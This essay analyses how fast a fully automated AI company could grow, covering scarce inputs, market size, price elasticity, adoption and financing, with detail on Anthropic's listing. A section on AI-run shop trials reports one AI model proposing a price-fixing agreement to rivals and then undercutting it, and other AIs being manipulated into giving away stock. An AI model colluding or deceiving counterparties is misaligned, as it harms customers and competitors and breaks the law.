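### Who would earn the profit?

Scarce inputs also affect how much money the company has left to reinvest. Chatterji and his coauthors consider a world in which every company can hire AI "geniuses" at a price close to zero. In that world, good ideas cost little, and the profit from them may go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as the few suppliers of compute, or to customers who use AI to find the lowest price. If the automated company alone had such AI, it could keep more of the profit until rivals caught up.

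Patel expects companies to protect their profits with intellectual property and data from their own operations, since anyone could copy equally skilled AI workers. Chatterji and colleagues are less sure. They ask how long AI would need to uncover a competitor's most valuable secrets, and note that companies may find it impossible to hide them. Data about a company's own machines or customers is probably harder to reproduce than an idea, because a rival would have to run a similar business to collect it.

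Installing equipment, reorganizing departments and moving to a new process are also expensive. Economists call these expenses adjustment costs. A company with lower adjustment costs than its competitors can keep the difference as profit for a while. Suppose competitors spend $100 million to convert a factory to a new product, and the automated company plans the job well enough to spend only $40 million. It can earn up to $60 million more on each factory until the others learn to do the same.

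Adjustment costs are especially high at companies whose products pass through many connected steps, because changing one step disrupts the next. Chatterji and his coauthors think this could favor new companies that design their processes around AI from the start, though established ones may have better access to compute. A company growing tenfold a year would mostly avoid these costs. After one year, 90% of its operations would be new, so it would spend far more on building new operations than on converting old ones.

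### Redesigning products to avoid weak links

The company's AI engineers might get around weak links by redesigning its products and processes to need less of whatever is scarce. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves some room for this. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they went from doing it by hand to using an ox and plow, and then GPS-guided tractors. Each new method raised output at a task that would otherwise have held farming back. Jones and Tonetti also note that machines replace labor more easily when companies can automate further tasks than when the set of automated tasks is fixed.

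In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose the engineers halve the materials, machine time and physical work that each product needs. The maximum output then doubles, from 2.5 to 5 times the original level. If they could repeat this every year, the company could double its output annually through redesign alone, without adding machines. That would be extraordinarily fast progress for most physical products, and it would eventually be limited by the minimum steel or energy that a product needs.

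The company can also choose its products. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. An economy needs both, but a company can leave them to others and sell software, engineering designs or financial services, which depend much more on cognitive labor. The company would then depend more on customer demand for these products.

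Historical estimates of elasticity probably understate what redesign could do, because they come from companies whose engineers were scarce and expensive. But redesign takes time even with unlimited engineers. A new battery has to go through thousands of charging cycles before anyone knows how long it lasts. AI can reduce the number of designs the company needs to test and run many tests in parallel, but each test still takes just as long. So a reasonable guess is an elasticity well below 1 over a few months and a higher one over several years.

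### Trials of AI-run businesses

Several AIs have already run small businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claude lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below their value.

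The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave the AI software to track customers, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It changed the models and the setup together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. The AI also remained easy to manipulate. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away all its stock, which bankrupted it.

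Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an AI runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The score is the average of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the AI starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments.

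Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it started with the usual $500, its money grew about 22-fold in a year. This is weak evidence of how fast a large company could grow, because a business this small can multiply its money many times without running short of customers or suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then undercut it. Such an agreement between real companies would usually be illegal, so an automated company that behaved this way might be growing unlawfully.

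In 2026 Andon Labs put AIs in charge of real shops with human staff. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon Labs cofounder Lukas Petersson as saying that there are no human "decision-makers", although people do the physical work and Andon Labs formally employs them. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the AI Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit for the San Francisco shop. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

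Early on, the shop had taken in only $2,000. In Retail Owner's *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Petersson's colleague Backlund says Luna can do each task individually but may lack "a strategic element". By September, a visiting reporter had found the shop without customers and losing money fast. Choosing what to sell is cognitive work, so the AI's judgment may be part of the problem. A fully automated firm would not have this weakness, because its AI could do all cognitive work well.

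An AI called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm that opened in April. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a promising start. Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks, hired two baristas and sold 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 to a customer who planned to give them away. The café took in over $4,000 in its first two weeks. But Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left by early May.

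Neither shop tests the advantages that would matter most to a fully automated firm. A single AI manager runs each one, with no additional copies, no research and little money to expand. Both sell physical goods to walk-in customers. It is also hard to know how much of the losses to blame on the AI without a similar shop run by a human for comparison, since many people also fail at running cafés.

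The café shows that even cheap cognitive labor can cost too much for a business that earns little. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Fifty dollars of compute is far too much to spend on managing $50 of daily sales, though it would be a low price for a day of skilled engineering. Free tokens would cut the café's losses, but it would still need more customers.

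## How much would customers buy, and at what price?

A company that can produce far more than before still needs customers who will pay for the extra output. Its revenue can't exceed the total that customers would spend, and how fast it can approach that limit depends on how quickly they change what they buy.

### The size of the market

In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated how much OpenAI could earn from its existing and near-future products. World output was about $110 trillion a year, and Epoch AI assumed that tasks people can do remotely made up about 20% of it. It also assumed that AI would make this work 10% more productive on average and that OpenAI would collect 10% of the gain. The result was about $220 billion a year. Epoch AI called the last two percentages speculative, but the estimate looks reasonable so far. About a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized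 revenue of roughly $131 billion.

A fully automated firm could sell something more valuable, because its AI would do the work itself instead of helping people do it faster. An employer who buys such labor saves the worker's wages, so the calculation must also include the share of world output that goes to wages. The right-hand column below assumes that this share is half and that a fifth of wages pay for work done at a computer.

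| Step | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $110 trillion |
| Part that goes to wages | no separate step | 50%, or $55 trillion |
| Part for work done at a computer | 20%, or $22 trillion | 20%, or $11 trillion |
| Part that AI adds or does | 10%, or $2.2 trillion | 100%, or $11 trillion |
| Part that one seller keeps | 10%, or $220 billion | 10%, or $1.1 trillion |

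The final figure is five times Epoch AI's. Assuming that AI does all the work, instead of adding 10% to it, raises the result tenfold, and counting only wages halves it. Today's AI falls somewhere between the two columns, since no model in Epoch AI's November tests met the standard for a human employee.

Once AI can do all the work, the seller's share is the assumption that matters most. The next table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are guesses.

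| Assumption | Range | One seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Part of world output that goes to wages | 40–60% | $0.9–1.3 trillion |
| Part of wages for work done at a computer | 15–35% | $0.8–1.9 trillion |
| Part of the value that one seller keeps | 5–50% | $0.6–5.5 trillion |

A market this size could support very fast growth, but not for long. Starting from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, a company growing 10× a year would reach $1.1 trillion in just over a year. At 3× a year, it would take a little under two and a half years. If the company could keep half the value, it could grow 10× a year for almost two years, or 3× a year for almost four.

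Selling software to human workers could bring in much less revenue. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year at roughly current prices. His benchmark price for a business seat is $240 a year, a tiny fraction of an office worker's salary.

### How much of the value can the seller keep?

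Peterson splits AI companies' share of customer spending into two factors. The first is the fraction of spending that reaches AI model developers after cloud providers, consultants and software companies are paid, and the second is the fraction of developers' income that goes to the companies in question. Customers also keep some of the value, or they would have no reason to buy. Suppose customers pay half of what the work is worth to them, half of that reaches developers, and one developer makes 40% of all developers' sales. That developer then receives 10% of the value, as in Epoch AI's estimate. If it had no close rivals and sold directly to customers, it would receive 50%.

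The available evidence is closer to the lower figure. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that consumers' surplus from AI (what it is worth to them beyond what they pay) is about ten times AI revenue. Sellers would then get about 9% of the total value. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate that this surplus rose by $37 to $53 per user per month between 2024 and 2025. That gain is about twice the monthly price of Peterson's business seat. Cloud marketplaces also take a share of what customers pay. Peterson cites reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through these marketplaces, whose fees took about 16% of those sales.

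Investors seem to be counting on much more than today's sales. Peterson worked backward from the prices investors paid for shares earlier in 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. To justify those valuations, the two companies would together need $2.79 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years if investors want a 15% return and a quarter of revenue becomes free cash. They would need $733 billion if investors want a 10% return and 40% of revenue becomes free cash. If customers worldwide spent an illustrative $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would have to collect 56% of it in the first case and 15% in the second. Peterson stresses that the calculation cannot show what investors actually expected, but the size of the higher requirement helps explain why he looks for other kinds of income that AI companies might have.

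### What happens to revenue when prices fall

The $11 trillion in wages is what people pay for computer work at human prices. If AI makes the work cheaper, customers will buy more of it, and the effect on revenue depends on how much more. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a large company buys 1,000 contract reviews a year at $130 each, and the price falls 13-fold to $10. If the elasticity is a constant e, the company buys 13^e times as many reviews, and the seller's revenue is multiplied by 13^(e − 1).

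| Elasticity | Reviews bought | Total spending | Revenue multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7,800 | $78,000 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 13,000 | $130,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 21,700 | $217,000 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 169,000 | $1,690,000 | 13 |

So a huge price cut adds little revenue unless the elasticity of demand is well above 1. A 13-fold cut alone would triple revenue if the elasticity were about 1.4, and raise it tenfold if it were about 1.9.

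The 13-fold fall is an empirical estimate from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, which tracked the cheapest way for an AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the price of lithium batteries. They also give an example of a much steeper fall. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

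Other measures give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but reports that running the best models became more expensive over the same period. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for the quality of each model. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens reasoning through each task.

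The 13-fold figure applies to buyers who want last year's quality as cheaply as possible, but many buyers want this year's quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much as two years earlier, yet the average price customers paid per token barely changed. As cheaper options appeared, customers moved to better models. An AI developer can therefore keep its average price up as long as it keeps improving its product.

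### Measured elasticities

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly buyers respond to price. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because several providers often sell the same one at different prices. Simply comparing cheap models with expensive ones would be misleading, since the expensive ones are usually better. Using daily sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, they estimated an elasticity of 1.08 after accounting for differences between models. The estimate was 1.11 when they also accounted for differences between providers and for each model's day-to-day popularity. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

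The elasticity for AI services as a whole is probably lower. A provider that cuts its price gains customers from other providers of the same model, but not if they all cut prices together. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. But the estimate covers only short-run responses. After prices fall, a company may need a year to find new uses for AI and build them into its operations, and Demirer and colleagues think the long-run response could be considerably larger.

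Peterson gives a recent example of sales volume growing much faster than sales value. On the cloud platform Vercel, customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the total value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%.

None of these estimates covers AI that can replace a whole worker, and the elasticity for such AI would probably vary greatly with its price. If an AI accountant costs $60 an hour and a human one $50, few employers will choose the AI. If its price falls to $40, many will switch, so a modest price cut brings a large increase in sales. Once most employers have switched, a further cut to $4 increases sales only if they want more accounting, and a company's need for audits is limited. Demand for software, research or entertainment might keep growing as prices fall much further.

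A company without rivals would also not cut its price this far, because when the elasticity is below 1, raising the price increases revenue and reduces the total cost of supply. Revenue shrinks to 0.6 of its former level only if competitors force the price down.

### How fast do buyers adopt?

Businesses take time to start using AI even when it would clearly save them money. They have to compare suppliers, negotiate contracts, check how each supplier handles their data, connect the AI to their systems and change how employees work. Laws often require a licensed professional to approve a prescription or a building plan, even if an AI prepared it. Managers may want to see the AI perform well for several months before they let it handle payments or patients.

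In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. That is a large share for such a new technology, but many companies have hardly begun to use AI this way.

Sales to a customer can grow quickly after the first purchase. According to OpenAI figures cited by Peterson, companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 received about four times as many output tokens nine months later. That is a pace of more than 6× a year without any new customers, although the Vercel example suggests revenue may have grown less. Customers also switch to new models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none of the ten had existed in February.

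The first adoption is therefore the slow step, and AI developers are spending money to speed it up. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help customers build AI into their work. A fully automated firm could shorten the technical work by giving each customer a team of AI engineers within hours, but it would still have to wait for the customer's board to meet and for regulators to approve new procedures.

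Such delays can postpone a company's sales growth without slowing it. If every customer needs nine months to decide, but ten times as many start deciding each year, sales still grow 10× a year, starting nine months later. The delay would matter little to a company with years to grow, but a great deal to one with a six-month lead over its rivals, because customers who needed nine months would decide only after the rivals had arrived.

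Customers' trust may protect an established company from cheaper competitors. In data from Demirer and colleagues, open-weight models cost around 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but closed models handled about three quarters of the tokens in December 2025. Closed models may have been better in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, or buyers may have paid extra for a familiar name, better support or greater privacy.

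### Selling AI labor or entering other industries

The company could avoid much of this delay by selling finished products. A family buying insurance does not need to know how to use AI, and it can switch insurers without reorganizing anything. The company would also compete for money that customers already spend, so it would not have to persuade them to buy something new.

Entering an industry usually brings in more revenue than selling labor to it, but not necessarily more profit. Suppose the companies in a hypothetical industry have yearly sales of $1 trillion. They spend $200 billion on computer work and $700 billion on materials, buildings and physical work, and keep $100 billion as profit. If the AI company did all the computer work for half the current wages, its revenue would be $100 billion. If it instead entered the industry and won a third of the customers by charging 10% less,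 its revenue would be $300 billion, but it would have to pay about $233 billion for materials, buildings and physical work. That would leave $67 billion, compared with $100 billion from selling labor. Both figures exclude the cost of compute.

Different numbers could change the result of this comparison. Some industries need little besides cognitive labor, so the company could take over sales there without spending much on anything else. In others, existing companies would refuse to buy from a supplier that might soon compete with them, so the company could earn revenue only by entering the industry directly.

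Peterson describes several early examples of both strategies. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the cost of making one protein fell by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share. OpenAI has also taken a majority stake in a business that installs AI for customers, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology startup. Service businesses would have to become much larger to matter at this scale. Accenture, one of the world's biggest consulting companies, generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, while Peterson's more demanding case requires $330 billion a year from OpenAI alone.

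A product may also depend on things that the AI company does not own. A company with its own robots, factory or sales network can bargain for a large part of the profit or do without the AI company. The robot maker Figure, for example, decided to develop its own AI because it needed models made for its robots, and OpenAI's interests were much broader. Drug companies have a similar advantage because of their experience with trials and regulators.

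### Who buys if wages fall?

If AI replaces most people who work at computers, they will have less to spend, and companies could have too few customers for what they can produce. This is a serious worry for the economy as a whole, but whoever receives the money that employers save on wages can still spend it. In the example of full automation, workers lose $11 trillion and one AI company receives $1.1 trillion. The other $9.9 trillion goes to rival AI companies, to employers as higher profit, or to their customers as lower prices.

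Shareholders may spend their income on different things than workers do, and they tend to save more of each extra dollar, so sales of groceries and cars could fall. Total spending holds up only if somebody borrows or invests those savings. Investment in AI is already a noticeable source of demand. Epoch AI estimates that US spending on data centers, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Governments can also be customers, as the US National Laboratories are for OpenAI, and they can tax profits and pay the money out to households. A fast-growing automated company would also be a large customer for chips, power plants and buildings.

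Spending might still drop before investment replaces it, because an employer can lay off an office's staff in a month, while a new power plant takes years to plan and build. A single company that automated would barely reduce its own sales by displacing wages, since even $1.1 trillion of revenue would equal only 1% of world output. If many companies automated at once, they could all have poorer customers, especially the companies that sell to households.

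### Could revenue reach the size of the world economy?

You and Bye point out that if leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing 3× a year, it will match the current world economy in about six years. From $105 billion in August 2026, six triplings give about $77 trillion, and a seventh would go far past the world economy's $110 trillion. They call this extrapolation very naive and not a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the whole economy.

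A company's revenue also differs from its contribution to GDP, which is only the value it adds. If an AI company earns $100 and spends $60 of it on electricity and other supplies, it contributes $40. A company's revenue could therefore equal a tenth of world output even if the company contributed much less than a tenth.

Some forecasters use a similar extrapolation to predict when AI will match people at most cognitive work. If a company's revenue grows 10× a year from $10 billion at the end of 2025, it reaches $10 trillion by the end of 2028. They argue that a company could hardly earn that much unless its AI could do a large part of the world's work, so such AI should exist by then. Critics call this circular, because revenue can reach $10 trillion only if AI becomes that capable. Fast growth so far does not show that the trend will continue, and anyone who doubts that AI will become that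 capable should also doubt the trend.

The critics are right that past growth doesn't prove the trend will continue. But past revenue is some evidence of how fast AI is becoming useful, because customers pay only for what already works. According to You and Bye, how long the trend lasts depends on whether AI keeps setting off surges like those that followed ChatGPT and coding agents. The dispute matters less for a fully automated firm, because its AI is assumed to be able to do all cognitive work. The open questions are how much of that work people will buy and how fast.

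Expectations at Anthropic illustrate how far revenue can lag behind capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be only one or two years away, or considerably further. To explain the dangers, he asks readers to imagine 50 million such "geniuses" appearing in about 2027, but he doesn't put a price on their work in that passage. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has forecast revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. If its 2026 revenue is about $50 billion, revenue would only about double each year.

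If 50 million AI geniuses earned $200 billion, each would bring in $4,000 a year, less than a tenth of what many office workers earn. Both figures can be right if the geniuses arrive later than 2027, if companies take years to put them to work, or if competition makes their labor very cheap. Companies also tend to give investors forecasts they are confident of meeting. But Anthropic has strong reason to study its customers closely, and its forecast is well below the roughly $450 billion in 2028 revenue implied by You and Bye's extrapolation of 3× growth a year.

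## How fast could it raise and reinvest money?

A company can pay for its growth out of profit or with money from investors, lenders and suppliers. One identity covers both:

growth of capital in a year = (profit margin × sales per dollar of capital × share of profit kept) + outside money per dollar of capital

Capital here means money and physical capital together, measured at the start of the year. In the earlier example of a company whose revenue doubled to $20 billion, the 40% rise in capital came from a 30% margin and $1.33 of sales per dollar of starting capital.

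With the same margin but only one dollar of sales per dollar of capital, a company grows 30% a year and takes more than four years to triple. To triple in one year, it has to add $2 of capital for every dollar it started with. Profit supplies $0.30, so the other $1.70 must come from outside. That outside money comes to $17 billion for a company with $10 billion of capital, and $1.7 trillion for one with $1 trillion.

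A company also grows faster if it reinvests its profit sooner. If every dollar of capital earns $2 of profit a year, a company that reinvests once a year triples its capital in a year. One that reinvests its profit every day grows more than sevenfold, because the new capital starts earning right away. Most of this advantage would disappear if new machines took a year to arrive.

### What automation does to profit

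Suppose a company has $100 of capital and $100 of yearly sales. It spends $40 on cognitive labor and $50 on everything else, which leaves $10 of profit. AI then does the cognitive work for $5 of rented compute. Next, AI managers keep the machines running longer and hold less inventory, so the same capital produces 50% more. Finally, rivals automate too, and prices fall by 30%.

| | Profit margin | Sales per dollar of capital | Growth from profit alone | Outside money needed to triple, per dollar of capital |
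|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 10% | $1.00 | 10% | $1.90 |
| AI staff | 45% | $1.00 | 45% | $1.55 |
| AI staff, machines used more | 45% | $1.50 | 67.5% | $1.33 |
| The same after prices fall | 21% | $1.05 | 22.5% | $1.78 |

Even in the best case, the company needs outside money for two thirds of the capital it adds when it triples. Lower prices then eliminate most of its gains from automation.

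The company could grow faster from its own profit by renting its computers and offices instead of buying them. A business that rents them might have $5 of sales per dollar of capital. With a 45% margin, its capital would more than triple in a year without outside money. But the landlord would have to raise the money to buy the computers, backed by the tenant's promise to pay.

### Selling shares

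Anthropic has relied on investors for nearly all its money. Mowshowitz calculates from its listing documents that it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its business brought in only $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that at the end of June only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash.

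Anthropic has these reserves despite a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid nobody. Cash flow is a better guide to how fast a company can reinvest than a loss of this kind.

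Before Anthropic went public in November, Bloomberg reported that it hoped to raise at least the $86.2 billion that SpaceX had raised in its listing (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares directly to seven business partners (Anthropic, 2026), so it received about $118 billion before fees in exchange for roughly 8% of the company.

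The sale nearly doubled Anthropic's money capital, from $131 billion to about $249 billion, and put the company far ahead of earlier trends. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated that Anthropic had received about $30 billion by September 2025 and that the total was growing 3.5× a year. Their extrapolation, which they called reckless, gave $270 billion by July 2027. The total reached about $259 billion eight months before that date, after growing more than 6× a year.

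The next increases will be harder. To triple its money capital again, Anthropic would need about $500 billion, a third of its value at the listing. The tripling after that would take $1.5 trillion, all of that value. A company can keep growing this way only if its market value rises about as fast as its capital.

### Why investors pay in advance

Anthropic's listing price was about 18 times its annualized revenue at the end of October. Investors pay this much because a shareholder can lose only the price of the share but can gain many times that. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a 15% chance of being worth $20 trillion in five years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. If the investor wants an average return of 15% a year, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion to them today. So a company might be able to finance explosive growth even if most investors thought such growth unlikely.

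It also means the share price can jump as soon as investors believe that full automation works, long before customers have paid for it. Estimates of such a company's value would vary widely. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. Anthropic could have raised about $17 billion more by selling the same number of shares at $95.

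Shareholders normally get votes, regular accounts and a claim on future profits. Anthropic gave its new shareholders little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. The business partners' shares carry votes only where the law requires it. Investors still paid more than the company had first asked. A fully automated firm might therefore raise a lot of money while giving outsiders little say in how it is run, though rivals and governments would also see from its accounts how fast it was growing.

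### Borrowing

Lenders are usually more cautious than shareholders because someone who lends at 8% gets 8% whether the company doubles or grows tenfold. Suppose safe bonds pay 4.5% and the lender would get half the money back if the company failed. An 8% loan is then worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 6% a year, which is hard to achieve for a company trying to triple every year.

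Anthropic has borrowed relatively little. Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026) puts its debt at $6.2 billion. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, do much of the borrowing for AI, and they have other profitable businesses to repay it from. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion this year, more than twice last year's amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, so total sales of these bonds must be about $3.8 trillion a year.

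By September, lenders were already cautious about AI bonds, though they bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). The extra interest that investors demand on hyperscalers' bonds had risen by about 0.25 percentage points this year, compared with 0.04 for highly rated companies in general, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by The Information. That increase is small for companies with large profits, but weaker borrowers faced much tougher terms. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest, accept 98.5 cents for each dollar it borrowed, and promise to repay part of the loan early.

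Physical delays can also make lenders more careful. When the power supply for a data center in New Mexico was late, Oracle, the intended tenant, told the developer that events beyond its control should excuse or postpone its obligations. Lenders to other projects then began to examine their contracts more closely. No major borrower has withdrawn a deal because of the tougher terms, so the main effect so far has been to raise the cost of borrowing.

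### Money from suppliers and customers

Suppliers can finance a customer by buying its shares or by letting it pay over many years. Anthropic's seven partners, which include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all supply chips, memory or computing, or make parts for companies that do. Money they invest in Anthropic can come back to them as orders.

A supplier with a high profit margin can have a stronger reason to invest in a customer than an ordinary shareholder does. Suppose a chip designer buys $1 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends the money on the designer's chips. If the chips cost $400 million to make, the designer has paid $400 million for shares worth $1 billion. The designer gets this discount only if it would not otherwise have sold the chips. During a shortage, it could have sold them to someone else for cash, so it gains much less from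 the deal.

Long-term contracts provide far more money than these share purchases. By the end of September, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Deutscher writes that leases with Google and Broadcom account for almost a third of this, and that deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each. Purchase commitments, which are part of the total, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Contracts like these let data center developers borrow to build long before Anthropic has the money to pay for everything.

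Only about $70 billion falls due in the next twelve months, less than a third of what Anthropic has after the listing. Later payments depend on growth. The full amount, spread evenly over eight years, would be $112 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion. Williams concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this spending.

Waiting to be sure of demand is also expensive. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months in advance. In the third quarter it needed more than it had booked and had to buy the rest at short notice at a much higher price, which was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to Nolan. So even a company with plenty of cash may have to choose between making risky long-term commitments and paying more for compute at short notice.

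Customers can provide cash by paying early. If half of Anthropic's sales came from customers who paid for a year in advance, at dates spread evenly through the year, it would hold about $20 billion of their money at any time. This balance would grow with sales, but so would the work the company owed them.

### Buying companies with shares

A highly valued company can pay for an acquisition with new shares instead of cash. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion wants to buy a manufacturer worth $100 billion and offers 30% more than the market price. It issues $130 billion of new shares, and the manufacturer's owners end up with 8% of the combined company. The buyer gets factories, trained workers and customers without raising any money. The amount people save each year does not limit such deals, because the sellers exchange one set of shares for another.

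The internet company AOL did this on a large scale when it agreed to buy the media group Time Warner in January 2000. Time Warner had about five times AOL's revenue, but AOL's shares were valued so highly that its shareholders received 55% of the combined company. Regulators took a year to approve the deal. AOL's business then deteriorated, and the combined company lost almost $100 billion in 2002, mostly because it wrote down the value of what it had bought.

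An acquisition can multiply a company's revenue and physical capital several times. A fully automated firm might also run the acquired business much better, because it could replace the business's cognitive labor within weeks. But waiting a year for regulators would use up a six-month lead over rivals. Sellers might also insist on cash, remembering that AOL bought Time Warner with stock that later lost most of its value.

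### How much money is there?

The world saves a little over a quarter of what it produces, or about $30 trillion a year. Roughly half of this only replaces worn-out buildings and machines. The table compares the $118 billion that Anthropic received with several sources of capital. The figures for venture capital, sovereign wealth funds and the US stock market are Heninger and Kidd's from 2025, and those for world saving and new shares are rough estimates.

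| Source of capital | Approximate size | Anthropic's listing as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| World saving | $30 trillion a year | 0.4% |
| New highly rated corporate bonds | $3.8 trillion a year | 3% |
| New shares sold on stock markets | $0.5–1 trillion a year | 12–24% |
| US venture capital | $1.2 trillion in total | 10% |
| Sovereign wealth funds | $14.3 trillion in total | 0.8% |
| US stock market | $62 trillion in total | 0.2% |

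If a company raised $118 billion this year and tripled that amount each year, it would need more than $1 trillion two years from now, at least as much as all companies normally raise by selling shares. Five years from now it would need $29 trillion, almost all of the world's saving. If the amount grew tenfold each year instead, the company would need $12 trillion in two years' time and more than the world's total output a year later. Outside finance could therefore support tenfold growth for only a year or two from Anthropic's present size, but for much longer if the company started at $1 billion.

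Investors could move money out of existing assets, but somebody has to buy those assets from them, so this does not create new savings. Higher interest rates would lead some people to save more and other companies to invest less. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide. A company that earned 45% a year on its capital could easily pay more than other borrowers. Its profits would also become a large source of saving, unless competition eliminated them.

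### How finance could tighten

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, these companies could find it harder to meet their commitments, and their suppliers and lenders would suffer too. Such a shock could cut off finance for a company whose own business was doing well.

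AI shares had already swung sharply that autumn. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before the Bank published its report, though prices then partly recovered. Ortutay writes that several technology companies had recently abandoned plans to list. OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered its target private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

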